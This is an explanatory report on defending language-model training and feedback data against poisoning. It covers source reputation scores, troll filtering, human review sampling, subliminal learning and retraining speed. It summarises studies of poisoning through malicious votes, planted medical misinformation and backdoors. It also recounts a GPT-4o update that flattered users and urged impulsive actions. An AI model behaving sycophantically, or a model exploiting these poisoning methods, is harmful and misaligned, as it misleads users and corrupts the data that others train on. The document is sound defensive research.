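An attacker who comments on a newspaper's website can benefit from the newspaper's reputation, and enough such comments get through filtering to matter.

The remedy is to give parts of a page their own scores. A sensible rule is to trust a passage no more than the least trusted person who could have written it. For a newspaper page, this could work as follows:

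1. While extracting the text, the software marks each paragraph as part of the article, the comments or some other region.
2. Article paragraphs receive the newspaper's score, say 0.99.
3. Each comment receives the score of its account, if the page shows one.
4. Comments from unnamed visitors share a single score for that site's comment section.
5. The developer applies its threshold to each part, so it can keep the article and drop the comments.

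Most accounts will have posted too few comments for the developer to judge each account separately. Dong and colleagues had the same difficulty because 74% of their pages yielded fewer than five facts. They merged small pages with others from the same site until they had enough evidence, and split very large sites into smaller units. Merging comments with the article above them would bring back the original problem, so a developer should merge comments only with other comments.

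It can do this by changing the starting point of the conduct formula:

score = (accepted + 2p) / (accepted + rejected + 2)

Here, p is the share of all comments on that site that the developer has accepted. When p is 0.5, this formula is the same as the earlier one. If the developer has accepted 70% of a site's comments, a new commenter starts at 0.70 and falls to 0.28 after three rejections. Commenters on a well-moderated site therefore start with a higher score, but they don't inherit the reputation of its journalists.

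Graf and colleagues also suggest removing all comments before any other processing. This would be simpler and safer, but it would delete the answers on a programming forum, where users' posts are the most valuable part. Either approach depends on how well the software recognises the regions of a page. A single paragraph of a wiki article can have hundreds of authors, and the saved page doesn't show who wrote which sentence.

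### Telling helpful users from trolls

User feedback is the only kind of external content for which researchers have directly compared judging individual items with judging the people who sent them. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta made this comparison in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). Their models were small by current standards, but the comparison is still informative.

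They trained a classifier to recognise offensive messages from 200 examples, about ten from each simulated user. Half the users were helpers who labeled everything correctly. In the main test, the other half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were wrong.

To clean the data, the researchers split it into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and used the model to predict the labels in the part left out. They repeated this for each part. One method deleted every example where the prediction and the user's label disagreed. Another deleted everything from users who disagreed with the model too often. A third removed the worst users, then deleted the suspicious examples from the rest. The table gives the final classifiers' error rates; guessing would give 50%.

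| Method | Trolls give wrong labels | Trolls mark everything safe | Trolls send only hard-to-spot abuse, marked safe | No trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 31% | 21% | 21% | 4% |
| Judge each example | 19% | 20% | 31% | 5% |
| Judge each user | 23% | 20% | 38% | 6% |
| Judge users, then examples | 12% | 10% | 28% | 5% |
| Remove all trolling perfectly | 8% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

Judging users alone did worse in the main test than judging individual examples, because even trolls labeled some messages correctly, and deleting all of a user's examples discarded those too. Combining the two methods came fairly close to perfect removal. However, only 54% of the examples the combined method deleted in that test were trolling, and the rest were good.

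Against the trolls in the fourth column, whom Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls", both kinds of judgement did worse than doing nothing. These trolls sent abuse without obvious swear words and marked it as safe. The researchers suggest that the cleaning failed partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. But this can't explain every result. Judging each user reportedly caught 63% of these trolls' messages without deleting any of the helpers' messages, yet the error rate rose from 21% to 38%, which the paper doesn't explain. The case matters because a careful poisoner would also choose examples that the developer's model can't recognise.

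The researchers also tested a softer method on real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public:

score of a message = α × its own score + (1 − α) × average score of the user's other messages

With α at 0.5, a borderline message scoring 0.7 from a user whose other messages average 0.2 gets 0.45. Combining the scores this way found poor messages more accurately than judging each message alone. The test covered only 527 messages from 81 conversations, and it measured rudeness and low quality, which are easier to spot than deliberate poisoning.

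A year later, Meta judged users on a larger scale. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from the public to train a model to predict whether people would consider a chatbot's reply good. Removing users who disagreed with the model too often raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on careful ratings from paid workers instead helped much more. It raised accuracy to 88.8% with 22,928 ratings, about a quarter of the number of public votes. Training on both kinds of data raised it to 89.2%.

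The same study shows that someone who sends a chatbot unsafe messages can still vote honestly, so a developer should base a user's voting score on their votes rather than on their messages. The researchers called a conversation adversarial if their software flagged more than 5% of its messages as unsafe, which applied to about a quarter of conversations. Paid workers agreed with 80.9% of users' thumbs-up votes in those conversations, compared with 91.7% in ordinary ones.

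Users can poison a model through ordinary feedback. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated an attacker who could only ask a chatbot questions and vote on its answers. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 votes, 200 of them malicious. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the share of false answers rose from 5% to as much as 65%. The rate for false financial news rose from 34% to 80.7%, and still reached 73% with 10,000 honest votes, 100 for every malicious one. As with planted documents, the number of poisoned items mattered more than their share.

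The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious votes out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure programming habits were an exception, appearing in 60% of its open-ended answers after only 200 malicious votes. With a different training method, false answers reached 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. The researchers call the results of the two methods comparable, although the second method's figures are far lower.

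Hillel and colleagues did not test any defences. A score for each user might catch one account that votes 200 times on the same subject, but if 200 accounts voted once each, each score would be based on only one vote.

Some newer methods estimate each person's reliability while training on their ratings. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same circular logic as Google's fact scores, since it infers the best answer from reliable raters and identifies reliable raters by their answers. It is designed for inconsistent raters, but attackers who agree with one another would look very consistent. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) aims to withstand people who misreport their preferences to steer a model, without paying them to be truthful.

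### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known real-world test of source reputation. According to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*, the network started in April 2022, targets 49 countries and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in more than 33% of cases, and seven of the ten cited the network's articles as sources.

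Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with other questions in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* and found a smaller problem. Across four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% mentioned the network's sites, often with a warning. The researchers argue that the network shows up mainly where reputable sources have written little on a subject. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because NewsGuard chose claims that the network was already promoting. Its figure describes how chatbots handle those claims and is weak evidence of how they answer ordinary questions on Russia or Ukraine.

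Later findings are also mixed. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that in an investigation by the German broadcaster NDR, chatbots named the network as a source for only 2 of 30 questions. The network's German edition had published more than 800,000 articles in three years. A July 2026 study by the think tank Demos examined a different Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of the study's 3,000 answers supported the outlet's claims, another 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% refuted them.

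Live search explains these citations better than training does, because a chatbot can link to a page it has just retrieved. 24 Канал's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* describes web-traffic data from late 2025 in which the chatbot Claude accounted for almost 10% of the visitors who followed links from other sites to the News Pravda site. Demos also places the problem in live search, where chatbots may treat false material on a respectable-looking site as reliable.

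None of this rules out an effect on training. If only one in 2,000 of the 2024 articles entered a training set, at about 300 tokens each, they would supply 540,000 tokens. That is close to the smallest amount of planted text that shifted the largest model in Graf and colleagues' experiment, although the planted comments all pushed one claim and the articles push many. To separate the two explanations, an auditor could first ask the same questions with web search switched off. The next step would be to compare models trained with and without the network's pages, which only the developer can do.

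Blocking the network's domains is an obvious first step in filtering training data, but the same claims can still come in from other sources. NDR found that 80% of the German edition's sources were Telegram channels, including those of Russian state media. Centrum.cz reports that the network also exploits Wikipedia. Once a false claim reaches an encyclopedia article, it is judged by the encyclopedia's reputation, and a blocklist of the original sites doesn't remove it.

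### Telling the model where a text came from

A developer can put source labels in the training text and let the model learn how much to trust each label, instead of accepting or rejecting a source outright. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources*. They invented new names for well-known people and fine-tuned a model on statements about who each name referred to. They put one meaningless tag before statements that matched the other training examples and a second tag before statements that didn't. They then trained the model on new statements with the same tags and no other evidence. The model relied more on the statements with the first tag, so it had learned which tag to trust without being told.

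Labels can also make training more efficient. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, placed each document's web domain before its text, then left the domains out in a final phase so the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way needed 33% less data to match one trained in the usual way. Adding Wikipedia's address to a prompt made harmful output less likely, which suggests the model had learned to associate the address with a kind of writing.

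Neither experiment included a deliberate attack, so it's unclear how much labels would help against poisoning. They could limit the effect of a slanted source if the model learned to treat its claims as typical of that source. They could also help an attacker, because a comment on a newspaper's page would carry the newspaper's label and might influence the model more than it would without one. Like ordinary scores, source labels therefore need to be assigned separately to each part of a page.

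### What strict rules leave out

Attackers are rare among sources, so even an accurate rule excludes many more honest sources than dishonest ones. Suppose 100 of a million websites are malicious, and a rule catches 90 of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of the rest. The rule would exclude about 50,000 honest sites, or roughly 555 for every malicious one it catches.

Reputation filters are more likely to exclude trustworthy sites that are small or in minority languages. Accepting only sites with a PageRank above 0.5 would have excluded 65 of the 85 sites that Dong and colleagues judged trustworthy. Most small sites have few incoming links because few people know about them. Sites in minority languages have a further disadvantage, since fewer other sites in the same language can link to them and fewer reviewers can read them well enough to put them on an allowlist.

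Relaxing the rules for those languages is also risky, because an attacker can saturate them more easily. Strict and loose rules are therefore both riskier in these languages than in others. Paying speakers of the language to check a few hundred sites may be a better use of money than adjusting a threshold.

Scores based on agreement also penalise dissent. The first site to report a true but surprising fact disagrees with all the others, which lowers its score until they report it too. If a government controls most of the press in a language, the method could rate the official version as accurate and the few independent sites as unreliable. Starting from facts that people have checked reduces this danger, but only for subjects those facts cover.

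Excluding unreliable people can change what a model learns even when nobody is dishonest. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people who rated the harmfulness of prompts consistently were stricter than people who contradicted themselves. Using only the consistent raters' ratings changed the majority verdict for 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent raters' ratings changed it for 11. A developer who drops the inconsistent group to reduce noise would also make the model more cautious, perhaps without intending to.

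A developer can avoid some of these losses by excluding only sources with clear evidence against them. It can give less weight to a source with a middling score, accept only a little from it at a time, or have a person read its documents first.

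## What can human reviewers find, and how much must they read?

Reviewers can catch a poisoned document only if they read it and recognise that something is wrong with it. Nobody can read a whole web crawl, so the reviewers' success depends mostly on how the developer chooses documents for them to read.

### The chance of finding a poisoned document

Suppose a set of N documents contains k poisoned ones, and reviewers read n documents chosen at random. The recognition rate, r, is the share of poisoned documents that a reviewer who reads them identifies as suspect. Each document read has a chance of about rk/N of being both poisoned and recognised, so:

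chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − rk/N)ⁿ

The part in brackets is the chance that reading one document reveals nothing. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n readings reveal nothing.

The table applies the formula to 250 poisoned documents, the number that reliably planted a backdoor that triggers gibberish output in Souly and colleagues' models. The sample of 4,000 is the minimum Chinese guidance prescribes.

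| Documents to choose from | Documents read | All poison recognised | Half recognised | A tenth recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, from a web crawl | 4,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 1 million, all from new accounts | 4,000 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 10,000, all from one new supplier | 200 | 99.4% | 92% | 39% |

One in 40 of the supplier's documents is poisoned, compared with one in four million in the web crawl. Reviewers of the supplier's file are therefore almost a thousand times as likely to find a poisoned document, even though they read only a twentieth as much. Review works when reviewers can use records of origin to decide where to look. A developer can use these records to pick out a new supplier, a group of young accounts or the paragraphs added since the last crawl, and can read the sources with the lowest reputation scores first.

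For a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document, reviewers need to read about 3N/(rk) documents. If they recognize every poisoned document they read, that means 120 of the supplier's documents or 12 million from the crawl. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which takes about five minutes to read. At that length, reviewers would need 10 hours to read the supplier's sample and a million hours, or more than 500 working years, to read the crawl's.

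If a reviewer finds one of 250 poisoned documents, the other 249 are still in the training set. The developer has to use the provenance record to trace the rest, and hold back everything from the same source until someone has checked it.

### Lessons from testing cattle

Vets have worked on the same problem for decades, because countries that trade in cattle want to show that their herds are free of a disease. Only a perfect test of every animal could prove this, as Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*. Vets instead choose a "design prevalence", the infection rate they want to detect, and calculate how likely their sample is to miss an infection at that rate. A European opinion on foot-and-mouth disease, *Scientific Opinion on the assessment of the control measures*,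 uses the same "at least one" formula to calculate how many samples to take.

How much a clean sample should reassure a developer depends on how suspicious the developer was beforehand and how much poison the reviewers can recognise. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new supplier's file of 10,000 documents contains 250 poisoned ones. If reviewers who recognise half of all poison read 200 documents and find nothing, the chance falls to 0.9%. If they recognise only a tenth, it falls only to 6.3%.

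Meletis and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on the groups most likely to be infected. They add that vets can usually ignore false alarms in these calculations because they investigate every positive result. Developers also need to investigate every flag. If reviewers recognise half of the supplier's poisoned documents but also flag 5% of honest ones, a sample of 200 will produce about two or three correct flags and ten false ones. Rejecting the supplier at the first flag would be unfair, because a sample of the same size from an entirely honest file would also produce about ten flags.

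Documents from the same source tend to resemble each other, as animals in the same herd do. According to *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, a sample drawn from a few herds carries less information than its size suggests. Suppose 1,000 accounts have each posted 1,000 documents, and 250 of one account's documents are poisoned. Reviewers who recognize every poisoned document they read have a 25% chance of finding poison if they read one document from every account. If they read ten documents from each of 100 accounts, the chance is only about 9%, because they will probably not read anything from the account with the poisoned documents.

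### How well people recognise false text

Researchers have rarely tested whether people can recognize poisoned training data, so the best evidence comes from studies of how well they spot hoaxes, errors in scientific papers and other false or flawed text. Detection rates probably vary a great deal between attacks. Anyone would notice that half a document was gibberish, but a short comment praising one company looks like millions of honest comments.

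Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, tested whether people could spot Wikipedia hoaxes, which are articles about invented people, places or events. They chose 64 successful hoaxes and 64 genuine articles with similar length, links and layout. From these they made 320 pairs of one hoax and one genuine article, and showed each pair to ten paid raters. The raters had to pick out the hoax without searching the web or following links. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

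A score of 66% on pairs suggests, roughly, that raters recognised about a third of the hoaxes. If they recognised a share r and guessed the rest, they would score r + (1 − r)/2, which equals 66% when r is 32%. Real reviewers have a harder task, since nobody tells them that one of every two documents is false.

The raters tended to suspect short articles with few links, although the hoaxes in the experiment were usually longer than the genuine articles. The most convincing third of the hoaxes were typically about 2.7 times as long as the least convincing third. Accuracy ranged from 33% for an invented Malaysian television channel to 96% for the least convincing hoax. An attacker can choose to write convincing hoaxes, so average accuracy may overstate how often reviewers would catch them.

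Kumar and colleagues also trained a classifier, a program that sorts articles into hoaxes and genuine ones. It scored 86% on the same pairs when it could use the author's editing history and how other articles referred to the subject. It scored 47%, no better than guessing, when it could use only the article's appearance. Many hoaxes came from accounts opened to post them, while most genuine articles came from established users.

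The researchers had matched the articles on appearance, so the 47% does not show that appearance is always useless. But a careful attacker would also match the appearance of genuine articles. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), a later collection of Wikipedia hoaxes, notes that hoax authors follow the site's guidelines and usual structure to avoid detection. On one measure of style, the median was 9.5 for hoaxes and 9.4 for genuine articles.

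Wikipedia's volunteers seem to do much better than the raters. They check most new articles within an hour, and they can search the web, follow references and look up the author's history. Of the hoaxes eventually discovered, 90% were flagged within an hour of this check. The figure leaves out hoaxes that nobody has found and includes many crude ones, so it overstates how often volunteers recognize hoaxes. One hoax that Kumar and colleagues' classifier uncovered had been on the site for almost seven years.

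Expert reviewers also miss many errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which the *BMJ*, a medical journal, inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 of its reviewers. On average, the reviewers found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine errors, or about 30%. Other research, cited in *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, found that reviewers identified a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of clinical trials.

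More time and training may not help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that *BMJ* reviewers in one training trial spent nearly two hours on each paper. It also reports that training had no measurable effect on review quality across four trials. Results varied widely between trials, so a modest benefit is still possible.

A reasonable starting assumption is that reviewers recognize about 30% of the false or misleading documents they read, though they could recognize far fewer in a subtle attack. At that rate, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, reviewers would need to read 400 of the new supplier's 10,000 documents, or 40 million documents from the web crawl.

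### False medical articles

Alber and colleagues (2025) tested poisoning the Pile, a public collection of training text, with false medical articles written by a language model. A doctor might recognise the articles as false, but most reviewers would not. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the team generated 150,000 of them within 24 hours.

In one test, researchers at the hospital system NYU Langone replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. The model's harmful output rose by 4.8%. The poisoned models performed normally on standard tests, and NYU Langone says that the most popular open benchmarks could not detect them.

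The 2,000 articles averaged 500 tokens each. If the other documents were about the same length, one in 100,000 was poisoned, and even reviewers who recognised every poisoned document would have to read 300,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. Sorting by subject would greatly reduce the reading. If 50,000 honest documents discussed vaccines, for example, a doctor who recognised half of the false ones would need to read only about 160 documents on vaccines for the same chance. But the developer would first have to suspect that someone was targeting vaccines.

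The researchers also built an automatic check based on a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the check caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and that 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. People did much worse at detecting hoaxes and damaged papers, although those tasks were different.

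The check screens the finished model's answers, so it can protect patients after poisoned text has entered the training set. Developers could try the same comparison on documents before training, but a much larger share of the flags would be false alarms. Harmful answers must have been common enough in the test set for most flags to be correct. In a training set where one document in 100,000 is poisoned, a check that wrongly flagged only 1% of honest documents would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every poisoned document it caught.

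A knowledge graph also covers only facts that somebody has entered. It could contain facts that contradict a false claim about a vaccine, but it doesn't cover whether one company's shoes are more comfortable than another's.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some training data can change a model's behaviour without containing anything for a reviewer to recognise. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

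1. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune another model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" much more often than before.

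A person could read every list of numbers and see no sign of the teacher's preference. The preference seems to affect which numbers the teacher chooses, but in ways that mean nothing to a human reader. When the student learns to imitate those choices, its weights also move towards that preference.

The effect is strongest when the teacher and student started as copies of the same model, presumably because their weights connect numbers and preferences in similar ways. Draganov and colleagues point out that it almost disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained a student from the Qwen family on numbers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For synthetic data, the provenance record should therefore name both the generating model and the model it was built from. Data from an unknown modified copy of the developer's own model deserves particular suspicion, even if it contains only numbers or code.

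Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile in the open models they studied. It appeared when they used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also required the student to receive the same opening instructions in training and testing. In one case, fine-tuning raised the share of answers naming the wolf from 8.9% to 50.4% with matching instructions. When the researchers removed the instructions for the test, the share was only 12.9%.

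These limits make accidental transfer less likely, but they may not protect every developer. LoRA is widely used, and a supplier could guess the opening instructions. Cloud and colleagues also reliably found the effect when using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public.

Later experiments have extended the idea to other kinds of training:

- *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that preferences could pass between models that handle pictures, through an unrelated task involving images and numbers. The transfer grew stronger as the student trained on more of the teacher's data.
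- *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied preferences for 30 colours and found that a teacher's favourite could also make the student prefer similar colours. An auditor who asks about only one suspected preference could therefore miss part of the effect.
- *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trait could pass through a judge, a model that scores another model's answers. The student trained only on its own answers and never saw a word written by the judge. When the judge had the same preference but was built on another model, the researchers detected no transfer.

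In the judge experiment, the scores transmitted the trait, so even a reviewer who read all the text would not have found it. Developers who use AI judges should therefore record which judge gave each score.

Draganov and colleagues found that checks on the data also failed to remove the poison they had added, so they advise keeping provenance records and auditing the trained model as well.

### A sound review procedure

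The evidence supports a procedure along these lines:

1. Write down what counts as suspect and what a reviewer should do about it.
2. Choose most documents by risk and a smaller share at random.
3. Send each document to someone who knows its language and subject, together with its provenance record.
4. Have a second person read the riskiest documents without seeing the first person's verdict.
5. Mix in test items to measure how much the reviewers recognise.
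6. Investigate every flag, and check other documents from the same source.

Reviewers need written criteria because they otherwise look for different things. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites a survey in which 56% of scientific reviewers said they lacked guidance on how to review. For training data, the criteria could include text that does not fit the rest of the page, factual claims that contradict reliable references, and the same unusual opinion in posts from several accounts. The criteria should also distinguish suspected poisoning from bad writing, because a reviewer who removes every clumsy document will mostly remove honest ones.

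The random share protects against mistakes in the risk rules. If a developer reviews only files from new suppliers, an attacker who buys an old supplier will never have their files reviewed. Random reading is very unlikely to find 250 documents in a billion, but it can reveal a larger problem that nobody expected. It also shows how often reviewers flag ordinary documents. A developer might give it 10% or 20% of the reading time, though no experiment has established the best share.

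Subject knowledge matters most where false statements sound plausible, so a doctor should read medical text and a programmer should read code. Reviewers should also be able to search the web, since the volunteers who check Wikipedia can and the raters in Kumar and colleagues' experiment could not. For languages with few reviewers, the developer may have to admit less new material at a time so that the reviewers can keep up.

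### When a second reader is worth the cost

If two reviewers each recognise 30% of poisoned documents and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would recognise 51%, because both would miss 49% (0.7 × 0.7). In practice the gain will usually be smaller, because the two reviewers will often miss the same documents.

Double reading is a slightly worse way to discover whether a large file contains poison than using the same reading time to cover more documents. If two people both read the same 200 documents from the new supplier's file, they would have a 92% chance of catching at least one poisoned document. If each read a different 200, the chance would be 95%.

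Using a second reviewer makes more sense when reviewers will read all of a small file, when the decision about a particular document matters a lot, or when one reviewer might be careless or dishonest. *A behind-the-scenes tour of the IEDB curation process* gives an idea of how much one reader can miss. Staff at the IEDB, a database of immunology research, copy results from scientific papers into it. When a second person checked the entries for 97 papers, they found problems with 72. The problems included 102 errors and 74 cases of missing data, and about half of these were serious.

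The second reader should not know the first one's verdict, because it might influence their own. If the two disagree, a third person can decide. Frequent disagreement may mean the written criteria are unclear.

### Measuring the recognition rate

Developers can measure their own reviewers' recognition rate by mixing documents with known problems into the review work and counting how many the reviewers flag, so they do not have to use a rate from Wikipedia or medical journals.

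If reviewers catch 15 of 50 test items, the measured rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. For the supplier's file, reviewers might therefore need to read between 270 and 630 documents for a 95% chance of finding one. Using more test items would narrow the range. Combining results from several reviewers would too, although it could hide a reviewer who catches almost nothing.

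The test items have to be as difficult as the attack the developer is worried about. Kumar and colleagues included an easy test pair in every group of three pairs, in which the genuine article was about a country. Raters got 92% of these test pairs right but only 66% of the other pairs. The easy pairs worked for identifying people who were clicking at random, but anyone who used them to estimate recognition would have greatly overestimated it.

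A developer could therefore use a few easy items to check reviewers' attention and a larger number of difficult ones to estimate r. People who did not write the criteria should prepare the difficult items, since otherwise the test may contain only problems that the criteria already describe. Each test item also needs a label in the provenance record so that software can remove it before training, because any item left in would poison the model.

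### Screening with AI before people read

Software can read far more than people can, so developers often use it to choose which documents a person sees. Suppose 250 of ten million new comments are poisoned, and reviewers have time to read 2,000 and recognise half of the poisoned comments they read. If they choose comments at random, they have a 2.5% chance of finding any poison. If a screening model first flags 60% of the poisoned comments and 1% of the honest ones, reviewers can choose from about 100,000 flagged comments, of which 150 are poisoned. Reading a random 2,000 of these gives them a 78% chance of finding at least one poisoned comment.

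The gain depends entirely on the screening model recognising the attack. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most of the filter settings tested found none of the 100 poisoned examples in a set of 5,140. The researchers set several of the filters to flag the most unusual 2% of examples. A random 2% would have contained about two poisoned examples, so most of these filters would have helped a reviewer no more than picking examples at random.

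Filters like these flag unusual text, and a careful attacker tries to avoid writing any. The more closely the poisoned documents resemble good training data, the more reliably the filter directs reviewers to other documents. Reviewers should therefore also read some of the documents the filter has approved.

Screening software should also see the provenance record, since Kumar and colleagues' classifier beat people only when it had information from outside the article.

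The developer can test the software with the same items it uses to test people. It should record the two results separately, because the combined detection rate is the product of the two. If the software flags 60% of poisoned documents, and people read everything it flags but recognise 30% of the poisoned documents they read, the combined rate is 18%.

### Tired and dishonest reviewers

Reading thousands of harmless documents is dull, and a reviewer who has found nothing all week may stop expecting to find anything. It's hard to say how much this reduces their ability to recognize harmful documents. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites evidence that scientific reviewers' performance declines over time, but that evidence doesn't measure tiredness during a working day.

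A developer can measure how much reviewers' detection rate falls during a shift by spreading test items evenly through it. If reviewers catch 40% of the items in the first hour and 20% in the fourth, they would have to read twice as many documents in the fourth hour for the same chance of finding poison. Shorter shifts or a change of task would probably be cheaper than the extra reading. Reviewers who earn a fixed amount per document also have a reason to hurry. Kumar and colleagues gave raters a reason to be careful by refusing to pay those who failed the test pair.

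An attacker might bribe a reviewer or take a job as one. Developers often hire outside contractors to prepare fine-tuning data, and the same firms may supply reviewers. Someone who does both jobs could write a poisoned document and then approve it.

Assigning documents to reviewers at random limits the damage a dishonest reviewer can do. If one of 20 reviewers is dishonest, that person sees about 5% of the poisoned documents. If two different people read each document, at least one of them is honest. But if the developer always sends a supplier's files to the same reviewer, bribing that person is enough to get all of them approved. This can easily happen when only one reviewer knows the language, in which case the developer could hire a second reader from another firm.

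Test items can catch a dishonest reviewer who approves everything, but they are less useful against one who reviews honestly except when the document is the attacker's. Comparing verdicts from two readers is more likely to expose that reviewer. The developer should also record who approved each document, so that if a document is found to be poisoned, it can check the others that the same person approved.

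## How should automated retraining be approved and slowed?

The longer the delay between a stranger's input and a changed model, the more time people have to notice an attack before it reaches users. If a developer trains a new model once a year, site owners have months to delete spam and reviewers can work through suspicious documents. There may be no time for a person to read anything when a product learns from its users overnight. Fast retraining also lets attackers experiment, because they can check each new version to see whether their last attempt worked.

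A talk at AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, described how often companies retrain their models. Some train once on stored records, and others update daily. The fastest systems update the model after answering each request, before they answer the next one. Many companies are still at the slow end.

### Tay and the Gmail filter

*Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) describes the chatbot Tay as an experiment by Microsoft's research arm and its search engine, Bing. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on Wednesday 23 March 2016 and apologised that Friday for its posts. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began repeating racially and politically charged remarks within hours, and eventually produced its own. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users.

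It's unclear how much Tay learned from its users, though people often cite it as a model they poisoned. Some of its posts repeated users' messages, which a program can do without changing its weights. The posts Tay composed itself are better evidence of learning, but they could also have come from recent messages held in memory or offensive text in its original training data. Microsoft's public statements did not settle the question. Whatever the mechanism, strangers changed what Tay said in public faster than Microsoft could respond.

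The evidence from spam filters is clearer. Gmail's filter learns partly from users' reports of whether a message is spam. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead it by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, doesn't say how well any of them worked.

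### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that went wrong without an attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged impulsive actions. One change added a reward signal (a score that steers training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

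OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore in use for up to five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the product had 500 million weekly users.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the model because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

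The trial was a weak check on this fault because thumbs-up votes were among its measures. A model that has learned to win votes will probably do well in a trial that counts them. The trial would also be a weak check if attackers had cast some of the votes used in training and could vote in the trial too.

### What an attacker can do with votes

An attacker who votes on a chatbot's answers can't write them, but Hillel and colleagues, whose experiments on planting false claims through votes appear earlier, found this only a small obstacle. With suitable prompts, GPT-5 gave the answer the attacker wanted in 43% of tries, and a smaller model did so in about 47%. The attacker then votes for the false answers and against the true ones.

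Restricting users to votes still offers some protection. When the researchers put false examples about invented subjects directly into the training data, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. With votes alone, the model chose the false claim in at most 65% of multiple-choice questions, and the same number of malicious votes did not produce false open-ended answers about those subjects.

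A standard quality test would not have revealed either attack. After the researchers planted the false examples directly, the model scored 62.9% on a test of general knowledge, down from 63.2%. Its score also stayed roughly level when they used votes instead.

### Products that learn from live use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its Tab model several times a day. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests daily. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of how it learns. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average score for showing a suggestion is:

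0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training pushes Cursor's model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

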